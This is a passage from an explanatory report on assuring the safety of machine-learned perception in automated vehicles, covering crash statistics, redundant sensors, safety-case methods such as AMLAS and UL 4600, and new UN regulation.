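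For version A, the belief could come from code reviews, tests and experience with similar software. It is harder to justify for version B, because engineers have no validated theory of how trained models fail. To supply some of this missing knowledge, Dong and colleagues estimate how often each region of possible inputs occurs in use and what proportion of slightly altered inputs in that region the network misclassifies. They combine these estimates to calculate the probability that the network misclassifies a random input. The assessor can base a prior on this result, but the prior can be no better than the estimate of which inputs will occur.

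### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and analysts can use extreme value theory to estimate the risk of a crash from them. They record how close the car came to another road user in each encounter, fit a curve to the closest encounters, and extend the curve to a gap of zero, which is a collision.

The usual curve for values beyond a threshold is the generalized Pareto distribution. The probability of going beyond the threshold by more than y is

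(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, this becomes e^(−y/σ). Suppose a fleet comes within 1 metre of somebody 1,000 times per million kilometres, and σ is 0.15 metres. A collision lies 1 metre beyond the threshold.

| Shape ξ | Predicted collisions per million km |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.017 |
| 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 6.0 |

Analysts can easily be wrong about ξ by 0.1, because they have to estimate it from the rarest encounters in their data. The prediction changes by a factor of more than 350 between the top and bottom rows.

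The method also treats a collision as a more extreme near miss. This is reasonable for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, but less so for one whose detector completely misses a man in a dark coat, because the car then doesn't brake at all and its ordinary near misses give no warning. Near misses also wouldn't have revealed that a Cruise taxi would pull over with a woman underneath it.

### What simulation adds

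In a simulator, developers can create dangerous encounters on demand and run many copies at once. *TeraSim* (2025) presents a simulator that generates continuous traffic instead of replaying fixed scenarios, so users can estimate a crash rate. The researchers tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, a driving software package, in about 6,000 episodes over 936 hours. The simulated vehicle crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver.

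Simulation clearly showed that this planner was not ready, but a planner with a low crash rate would have been harder to judge. The researchers gave the module perfect information about traffic lights and nearby objects, so the result doesn't include perception errors. The crash rate also depends on how closely the simulated drivers behave like real ones. A discrepancy that changes the rate by 10⁻⁶ per mile wouldn't change the conclusion about Autoware, but it could matter for a planner with a low crash rate, because it is more than half the human rate the researchers used for comparison.

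### Crash records of driverless fleets

Human drivers have minor crashes often enough that a large driverless fleet's crash rate can be compared with theirs. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the largest record. Its *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

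| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The published figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. A count this small could easily have been different by chance. An exact Poisson calculation gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 85 to 99 per cent for the reduction in these crashes, so the benefit is large even at the lower end.

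The reduction varies by type of crash. The table gives crashes in which anyone reported an injury.

| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end crashes fell least. A driverless car can avoid running into others more easily than it can stop others from running into it.

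Waymo produced this comparison itself, though it uses methods from peer-reviewed papers and publishes the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has provided an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Operators of driverless vehicles had to report even trivial contacts, whereas human drivers often leave minor crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

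Of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from all companies, 159 were considered possibly worth reporting. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these. Their crash rate was 68 per cent lower than the human rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

For some types of crash, the numbers are too small to show much:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers (95% interval) |
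|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

The cyclist figure is consistent with either a large improvement over human drivers or a rate more than three times theirs. Waymo's later, much larger data set points to an improvement.

### How much depends on the human benchmark

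The two studies disagree about how often people crash. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas the IIHS benchmark used by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo assumes people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes, which raises its rate by a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from location. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland.

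Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is about three quarters below the human rate, so the choice of benchmark affects how large the benefit is more than whether there is one. Both benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

Neither study covers motorways, and Waymo's cities have little snow. Waymo also could not adjust its benchmark for the time of day. Its cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 crashed cars. But empty seats can't explain the whole benefit, because crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

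Insurance claims provide another check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models with modern driver assistance. Waymo's advantage therefore probably doesn't come only from having newer cars.

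These results apply to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for all driverless operators that report to the federal authorities. But a company with a typical mix could have twice the typical crash rate.

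The record also combines many software versions. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each one to allow a reliable comparison. The figures therefore show how the service has performed so far, and the latest version could be somewhat better or worse.

### Why fatal crashes remain unproved

In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about one fatal crash in the 50 million miles that Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

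A fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatal crash rate is below that of human drivers. Waymo has now driven twice that distance, but any fatal crash raises the required mileage, even one in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo car. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and a fleet that had two over the same distance would not yet have shown with 95 per cent confidence that it was safer.

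Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it does not have enough miles for a statistically significant result on them. Instead, it cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The simulation shows that the software can prevent many crashes caused by people, but not how often it would cause fatal crashes of a new kind.

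### Limiting what depends on the learned part

Crash records accumulate only after release. Before release, engineers can reduce the evidence they need about a learned component by limiting the harm it can do. The simplest way is to put a fixed limit on its output. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that could steer so hard that the driver could not hold the wheel. A conventional limiter on the steering force prevents this without using any information about the road. The driver can correct the milder errors that remain.

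A car without an attentive driver needs a monitor that checks more than force. Engineers can define a safety envelope, a set of conditions that the car must not violate, such as keeping enough distance to stop. A learned planner may then choose any action that keeps the car inside the envelope. If the car is about to leave it, a simpler controller takes over and brakes. For version B, the monitor could be version A's radar and distance rule.

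The monitor must still detect what is in front of the car. Even a perfect distance rule can't protect a small child if the radar has filtered out the child's echo. The envelope also protects only against hazards its designers considered. A rule about stopping distance would not have kept Cruise's taxi from moving with a person underneath, because the road ahead was clear.

Engineers can also use diverse channels, which detect the same object in different ways. Two channels can reduce missed pedestrians or false braking, but not both. Suppose each channel misses a pedestrian with probability 10⁻³ and falsely detects one on an empty road with probability 10⁻³, and the errors are independent. If the vehicle brakes when either channel detects a pedestrian, the probability of a miss falls to 10⁻⁶, but the probability of false braking rises to about 2 × 10⁻³. Requiring both channels to agree before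 braking swaps these two probabilities.

| Rule | Missed pedestrian | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either of two channels detects someone | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Brake only if both of two channels do | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Brake if at least two of three channels do | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

With three channels, a single error of either kind does no harm. The vote fails to brake if exactly two channels miss the pedestrian or all three do:

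3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶

### When channels fail together

The result depends on independence, as it did for the two radars in the fault tree. Suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as heavy rain. The probability of failing to brake becomes

0.05 × 10⁻³ + 3 × (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

This is about 17 times worse than if the failures were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Making every channel ten times more reliable would make the vote only ten times more reliable, instead of a hundred times. The shared part would be no larger than the independent part only if fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the failures had a common cause.

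Developers of conventional software have had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would contain different mistakes. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot confirm that versions fail independently at very low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Neural networks may also share weaknesses, for example if their training data lack the same rare situations.

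### BMW's framework

BMW used this kind of redundancy in its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. "L3" stands for Level 3, which means the driver may look away from the road but must take over when asked. Werling and colleagues describe the framework behind the system and use a simplified example to illustrate how it could reduce the amount of test data needed.

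A car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser sensor), and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Assuming no prior preference for any failure probability, the estimates are (0 + 1)/1,002, (1 + 1)/1,002 and (2 + 1)/1,002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about

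(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1,002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Engineers who tested the complete system as a black box would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the design appears to reduce the test data needed by a factor of 100.

The factor of 100 comes from this example, not from measurements in BMW's project. It also holds only if the sensors fail independently. If a shared cause made all three sensors miss the pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, the true failure probability would be about ten times the estimate. Yet a test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90 per cent chance of showing no shared failure. Ruling out a shared failure probability above 10⁻⁵ with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 encounters, and the design was supposed to avoid such a long test.

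Werling and colleagues recognise this and assume independence only for their first analysis. They note that radar and lidar may both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from its background. A fail-safe response can also share a cause with the failure that triggers it. For example, a slippery road that makes a car lose steering control may also prevent it from stopping in time.

Engineers can look for shared causes of sensor errors by listing the factors that could affect each sensor, varying them in experiments on a test track, and including the important ones in a Bayesian network. They keep a factor that affects several sensors in the model even if its effect is weak.

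How a team plans its experiments can determine whether it finds an effect. In one example with invented data, a team tests whether the distance at which a car's sensor detects a stopped vehicle depends on the vehicle's position and angle, the car's speed and the rain. The team first changes one factor at a time over 100 runs and finds no effect of the angle. It then tests all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each, 96 runs in total, and finds that the angle does matter. The first plan missed this because the angle had an effect only at higher speed, and the team had varied it only at low speed.

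This is a much better argument than assuming independence, and probably the most promising way to use redundancy with learned components, but it works only for causes that somebody thought to test. The framework also trains the sensors' networks on separate data sets, which should make identical mistakes less likely, though the data sets may share gaps, such as having few people in dark coats.

Shared failures also make the requirements for each sensor much stricter. In another example, the probability that the car fails to react to a partly blocked lane must be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. With three independent sensor channels, each can fail about once in 2,400 encounters and still meet this limit. If 5 per cent of the failures are shared, each can fail only about once in 100,000 encounters.

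### Disagreements and lost performance

Redundant channels will often disagree, especially when an object first comes into view. The radar might place something 30 metres ahead while the camera places it at 34, and the software has to decide whether they have found the same thing. In BMW's simplified design, the voter does not have to match objects, because each channel checks the stopping distance itself and sends only a request to brake. But the requests still have to coincide, so if one sensor detects a pedestrian half a second after another, the vote comes half a second late.

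A cautious monitor can also intervene too often. If it makes 20 decisions a second and wrongly brakes in one out of a million, it does so about once every 14 hours of driving. Each time, the car behind may hit the vehicle. Engineers can make the monitor wait for confirmation, as Uber did, but this also delays necessary braking.

Werling and colleagues reduce the conflict by separating comfort from safety. A complex comfort channel combines all the sensors and drives the car smoothly in normal conditions. The simpler safety channels intervene only if it does not react enough. Engineers can then accept mistakes by the comfort channel that they could not accept if it were the only controller. But ISO 26262 does not let BMW develop the safety channels to a lower integrity level, even though they back each other up, because none of them meets the safety requirement alone.

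Sometimes the easiest way to make a system safer is to have it do less. In another of the framework's examples, engineers advise against automatic lane changes because the sensors are unlikely to achieve the required failure rate. A hypothetical traffic-jam system hands control back to the driver in rain and before construction sites. Such limits make the product less useful. They can also raise the standard it has to meet, because BMW's goal is for the car to cause less harm than human drivers would in the same conditions, and people have fewer accidents where driving is easy.

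## How is the safety case for a learned component built?

The developers of version B may have an STPA, thousands of test results and a radar running beside the camera, but they still have to explain in a safety case which result supports which conclusion, and under what conditions.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim, which is a true-or-false statement such as "the detector meets its safety requirements". The developers divide it into narrower claims until they can support each one directly with evidence, such as a test report. They also give an argument for why the narrower claims are enough to establish the broader one, and state their assumptions, which the case relies on without proof.

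Many developers draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which gives each element its own shape.

| Element | Shape | Example for version B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The detector meets its safety requirements |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about developing the model and installing it in the car |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Results of staged encounters with pedestrians |
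| Context | Rounded rectangle | The streets, speeds and weather the car is designed for |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Analysis of the whole car found every requirement the detector must meet |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the test conditions are demanding enough |

Arrows connect each goal to whatever supports it, so a reviewer can follow any claim down to its evidence and see where evidence is missing. The diagram doesn't show whether the reasoning is good, because a circle looks the same whether the test it stands for is irrelevant or decisive.

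The assumption in the table is also a serious one, because the STPA may have missed a hazard.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which tells developers what to produce at each stage of making a model. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe six stages:

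| Stage | Main work | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide what the component must do to keep the system safe | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into terms a model developer can use | Performance and robustness requirements, with a check that they are adequate |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements, three datasets, a log of how the team made them |
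| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one | The model, a log of design decisions, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data its developers have not used | Verification results and a justification of the test data |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model and test it in the system | A log of assumptions, integration test results, plans for monitoring |

Each stage also comes with an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the project's details. The developers fill in the blanks and join the six diagrams to form the component's safety case. They often have to return to earlier stages. For example, if the model fails in fog at stage 5, they may need more fog images from stage 3 or a different requirement from stage 2.

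At stage 3, developers have to show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a stop-sign detector for British roads. Its images come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use. A different camera took the images, so they argue that it performs similarly to the one in the car. There are too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. A reviewer could reasonably ask whether synthetic rain affects the network in the same way as real rain.

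In Stage 6, the developers repeat the verification tests on the car's onboard computer, because the model there may differ slightly from the one they tested earlier. For example, a small computer may store the parameters with less precision, which can make detection worse.

### The argument around the component

AMLAS takes system requirements as its input, and the York group's companion method, SACE, supplies them. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) summarises SACE's eight stages. Engineers first define the system's operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and decide how the system should operate safely. They then divide the resulting requirements among the parts of the system and justify the design. The last three stages cover hazardous failures, what the system does outside its intended context, and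 verification.

Developers use AMLAS to show that a learned component meets the requirements assigned to it under SACE. The detector's safety case then supports one claim in the car's safety case. Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that neither method gives detailed guidance on how to write a good requirement for a learned component or judge whether it is sufficient.

### Following one requirement

Version B's requirement starts with the STPA constraint on braking for pedestrians within braking distance, about 15 metres at 50 kilometres per hour.

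The code needs several images to estimate distance and speed. Suppose the engineers therefore require the perception software to detect each visible pedestrian in the car's path in five successive images before the car comes within 20 metres of the pedestrian, and to estimate the distance to within 1 metre. The software may fail in at most one encounter in 1,000. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty in ML safety assurance* (2023) gives a similar example, a requirement that detection across a sequence of images be accurate enough to avoid collisions.

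The network outputs boxes instead of distances, so the engineers must convert the 1-metre limit on distance error into a limit on box error. Suppose the code calculates a pedestrian's distance from the bottom edge of the box, where the feet should be, and the camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road. If the box ends 10 centimetres above the ground, the calculated distance for a person 20 metres away is 21.5 metres. To keep the error below 1 metre at that distance, the box must end no more than about 6 centimetres above the ground.

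Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give a different example for pedestrian detection, in which a box may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Read literally, this sets no limit on boxes that are too small, which make a pedestrian seem too far away in version B. The right requirement depends on what the rest of the car does with the box.

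The complete chain might look like this:

| Level | Requirement or evidence |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Command full braking whenever a pedestrian is within braking distance |
| Perception | Find each visible pedestrian in five successive images before the car is 20 metres away, with a distance error below 1 metre, and fail in at most one encounter in 1,000 |
| Model | Score the pedestrian above the threshold and end the box within 6 centimetres of the ground, in all specified light, weather, clothing and postures |
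| Dataset | Include image sequences for every realistic combination of these conditions, with labels that mark where the feet touch the ground |
| Test | About 3,000 independent encounters without a failure, with people and places that do not appear in the training data |

The dataset requirement quickly becomes hard to meet. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions for the stop-sign detector, such as rain and glare, with three or four values each. That makes 1,728 combinations, although some can't occur in practice. Version B would need even more because people vary in clothing and posture.

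The developers also need two kinds of test data. Paterson and colleagues recommend including a large share of difficult but realistic cases, which helps find failures. But the 3,000 encounters have to match ordinary driving conditions to show how often the detector fails in use.

### The weakest link in the chain

*The Missing Link*, a paper on perception in automated driving, identifies a gap between safety requirements for the whole system and performance requirements for its components, and proposes a separate argument to connect them. Without that argument, a developer can meet a precise performance target that has little to do with safety.

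The stop-sign example shows how this can happen. The component must find stop signs in 95 per cent of the images taken within 80 metres of one. A detector could meet this requirement even if it missed one sign in 20 in every image. The model's target is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. A detector that found 90 per cent of the stop signs and never reported a false one would score 0.90 for stop signs but fail the 95 per cent requirement. Paterson and colleagues do say developers must show that the chosen score satisfies the component's requirements.

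*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives requirements for a model that detects lane markings, which is part of a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. It starts with a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for the car and arrives at a recall (the share of real markings the model finds) above 0.910 and a precision (the share of its detections that are real) above 0.995.

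Setting the model's required accuracy depends heavily on judgement. The paper calculates that the model needs an accuracy of at least 0.973 to prevent errors from persisting over 143 successive images, but it then chooses 0.889, citing validation results and other safeguards in the car. Those may be good reasons, but the paper leaves the full derivation to later work, so readers can't check whether the lower figure is enough.

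### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a similar lifecycle for AI in cars. Developers derive requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle, choose a design, prepare data, test the system and analyse how it could still cause harm. They use the results to build an assurance argument. If the argument isn't convincing, they go back and collect more data, add a monitor or narrow the conditions of use. The cycle continues after release, because new data from the road may undermine the argument. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the lifecycle to an object detector.

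UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists what a safety case must address but does not prescribe how to build the system. For example, a developer can choose a camera or a radar but has to explain how the car handles poor performance from that sensor. Herd and Heinemann (2026) write in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that an argument is valid under UL 4600 if evidence based on objective data supports all its claims.

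This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, since a standard that prescribed a particular training method could soon be out of date. The long list of topics also helps developers notice problems they might have overlooked. But two companies can address the same topic with very different amounts of evidence, so a lot depends on the assessor's judgment.

### How much a test result is worth

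Suppose a learned component must succeed at least 98 per cent of the time, and it passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5 per cent. If the tests are independent and flawless, the true success rate is very probably between 99.4 and 99.6 per cent. But some labels may be wrong, and the test images may not represent the conditions of use. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) includes these doubts in the estimate by using subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain beliefs.

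An "opinion" in subjective logic has three parts that add up to 1: belief b that a claim is true, disbelief d, and uncertainty u. With r successes and s failures, they are

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

The test results give a belief of 0.99495, a disbelief of 0.00500 and an uncertainty of 0.00005. To get a single estimate, analysts usually add half the uncertainty to the belief, in effect assuming even odds where they have no evidence.

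They then discount the opinion according to how far they trust its source. If their trust is t, they multiply the belief and disbelief by t and add everything they have removed to the uncertainty. A trust of 0.995 in the labels and 0.99 in the representativeness of the images gives a combined t of about 0.985. The new opinion is

b ≈ 0.9801, d ≈ 0.0049, u ≈ 0.0150

and the adjusted estimate is

0.9801 + 0.0150/2 ≈ 98.76 per cent

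Subjective logic treats doubtful evidence as missing information. Multiplying the pass rate by the two trust values would count all of it as failures, giving about 98.0 per cent.

The estimate is still above the target, but the developers can't claim with confidence that the component meets it. Each opinion corresponds to a probability distribution for the true success rate, which widens as uncertainty increases. An uncertainty of 0.015 is what analysts would have after only about 131 fully trusted tests, and it puts the lower end of the 95 per cent interval at roughly 96 per cent, below the target.

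Running more tests of the same kind would barely raise the lower bound, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels and the choice of images. With the same pass rate, the developers would have to reduce that uncertainty from 1.5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent to raise the lower bound to 98 per cent.

Developers can measure label quality by having people label a sample again. The results may be worse than expected. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 per cent of the time. Confidence that the images represent the road well is much harder to measure, and choosing between 0.99 and 0.999 may be little more than a guess.

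Counting half of the uncertainty as success is also a convention, and nothing suggests that a detector would work in exactly half of the situations its tests left out. Herd and Burton (2024) accept in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* that researchers still need to check how well such calculations capture the real statistical uncertainty. The 98.76 per cent is therefore best read as a sign that the evidence is weaker than one would expect from 40,000 tests.

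### When an assumption fails

A test result also says little about what happens when the assumptions behind it are wrong. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, divide the argument into two claims. One is that the system meets its requirements when the assumptions hold, and the other is that it remains safe when they don't. In ordinary probabilities, the overall chance of meeting the requirement is

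P(met) = P(A) × P(met if A) + P(not A) × P(met if not A)

where A means that the assumptions hold. Suppose the assumptions about version B's camera and the weather hold in 95 per cent of encounters, and the car then responds safely in 99 per cent. When they fail, it still responds safely in 60 per cent, for example because a monitor notices the problem and warns the driver in time. The total is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 97.05 per cent

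A perfect detector would raise this to 98 per cent. Raising the monitor's 60 per cent to 90, with the detector unchanged, would raise it to about 98.6 per cent. The developers might therefore do better to improve the monitor than to keep retraining the detector.

### Putting counter-arguments into the case

People who write a safety case usually want to show that the system is safe, and they can easily give too much weight to supporting evidence. One remedy is to include counter-arguments, often called defeaters, which are reasons why a claim may be false or why the evidence may not support it. For version B, a reviewer might object that the test images show few dark coats, or that the same team labelled the training and test images and may have made the same mistakes in both.

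Assurance 2.0, a method by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for doubts about the safety case, called defeaters, central. Developers record and investigate each defeater, then refute it, change the system or the argument, or state that some doubt remains. Waymo's approach to its safety case also includes counter-arguments.

Herd and Burton describe a method that gives a claim a confidence score of 3/5 if developers have eliminated three of its five listed defeaters. They stress that this doesn't mean 60 per cent confidence. The two remaining defeaters may be the most serious ones, and there may be a sixth that nobody has thought of.

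### Updating the case after release

A safety case can become wrong even if nobody changes the software, for example when a new type of electric scooter becomes popular. UL 4600 therefore includes safety performance indicators, measurements that developers attach to particular claims. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim no longer holds. Lagging indicators record events such as crashes. Leading indicators, such as the rate of low-confidence detections, may give a warning before anyone is hurt.

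Herd and Heinemann combine these indicators with subjective logic. In a simulator, they monitored a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. The network had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in earlier tests. The monitor checks whether the network misses too large a share of the nearby cones in each image. Confidence in the safety claim rises gradually while the network stays within this limit and drops immediately when it exceeds it.

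They chose a rule that reacts more strongly to a failure than standard Bayesian updating. After 10,000 successes in a row, a simple Bayesian estimate of the success rate would fall only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent at the first failure, which might not prompt anyone to investigate. With the stronger reaction, however, the resulting number is no longer a straightforward estimate of how often the network succeeds.

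The simulator also has the true position of every cone, which a real car lacks. If version B misses a pedestrian in real driving, its own records may contain no sign that anyone was there. The developers would need another sensor, or people checking recorded images, to find the miss. *CUBICS* (2026) uses field data to update beliefs about performance separately for each situation. For version B, this could stop thousands of easy encounters at noon from hiding a problem with low sun.

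Field experience can also reveal hazards that the original analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, its developers found that it could correctly identify cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue. A monitor that counted only correct diagnoses would have recorded these cases as successes. The developers had not listed incomplete marking as a hazard during design, so they went back to the hazard analysis behind stage 1.

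### Can a safety case become paperwork?

In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. Many involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case largely as paperwork. The Nimrod was a conventional aircraft, but learned components may make this problem worse because they leave a reviewer more dependent on the developers' account of the data and tests.

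Argument patterns can help developers remember to justify their test data, but they also make it easy to fill in the blanks without much thought. Listing defeaters, which are possible objections to the argument, can also become a formality if the team includes only those it already knows how to answer. Someone outside the project is more likely to raise a difficult objection, provided they have access to the evidence and enough time to study it.

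There is some evidence that people can use these methods on real projects. Teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. The closest example to version B is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a safety case for a learned component that detects pedestrians for automatic emergency braking. Paterson and colleagues report that this project confirmed that context is important, as is repeating the stages as developers learn more.

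These projects show that developers can produce such a safety case, but not that it makes the system safer or helps reviewers find mistakes. In 2022, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* criticised existing guidance for not defining detailed criteria for the evidence. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still listed how to choose precise safety metrics and how to justify data requirements as open questions. Researchers could test the remedies more directly by planting errors in several safety cases, such as a test set that leaves out wheelchair users, and comparing how many errors reviewers find with and without a search for defeaters.

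## How do regulators approve autonomous systems, compared with conventional ones?

Once developers have a safety case, someone has to decide whether it is good enough for the product to go on sale. For conventional products, this decision usually follows one of three routes, all of which work best if the product does not change after approval.

### Three routes to approval

An aircraft maker needs a certificate from an aviation authority before its aircraft can carry passengers. The authority reviews the evidence during development, including the DO-178C records for the software, and then approves the design. Later changes to the design also need approval.

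European car makers use type approval. An authority checks a sample vehicle against requirements, and the maker may then sell any number of cars of that type. The maker must also be able to show that its factory keeps building cars that match the approved type. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, tests some cars already on sale and can order a recall.

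| Route | Who decides before release | What the route assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Certification (aircraft) | The authority, after reviewing the design | The design stays the same unless the authority approves a change |
| Type approval (European cars) | The authority, after checking a sample | Every later car matches the sample |
| Self-certification (US cars) | The manufacturer | The standards cover the main dangers, and recalls can deal with the rest |

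Version B's pedestrian detector has fixed parameters, so it doesn't violate these assumptions between updates. But its developers will probably want to retrain it often, and the streets change between updates. A set test also provides less evidence about version B than about version A, because version B may stop for a pedestrian dummy every time and still miss a man in a dark coat.

### The UN rules of June 2026

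On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in two votes (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). In one, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part and voted unanimously in favour. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, added the same requirements to a 1998 agreement.

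Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a regulation under the 1958 agreement binds the countries that apply it, and that those countries recognise each other's approvals. A regulation under the 1998 agreement is instead a template that each country may adopt through its own lawmaking.

Both cover systems that perform the whole driving task under some conditions, from a traffic-jam system that lets the driver look away to a driverless taxi. They don't cover either version of the braking function, because the driver still does the driving.

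On 30 July the United Nations (2026) sent the treaty parties the text of the new global rules for driverless vehicles, which is to become Regulation No. 185, and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, which is sooner than the treaty procedure allows.

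A manufacturer that wants approval has to satisfy the authority on several points:

| Element | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited processes for managing safety throughout the system's life |
| Safety case | Show with claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk |
| Tests | Use simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that each test environment is credible |
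| Monitoring in service | Track how the cars perform after release and report significant safety events |
| Data storage | Record safety-relevant data in the vehicle |

The rules contain few tests with a fixed pass mark. A co-chair of the group that drafted them told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance figure.

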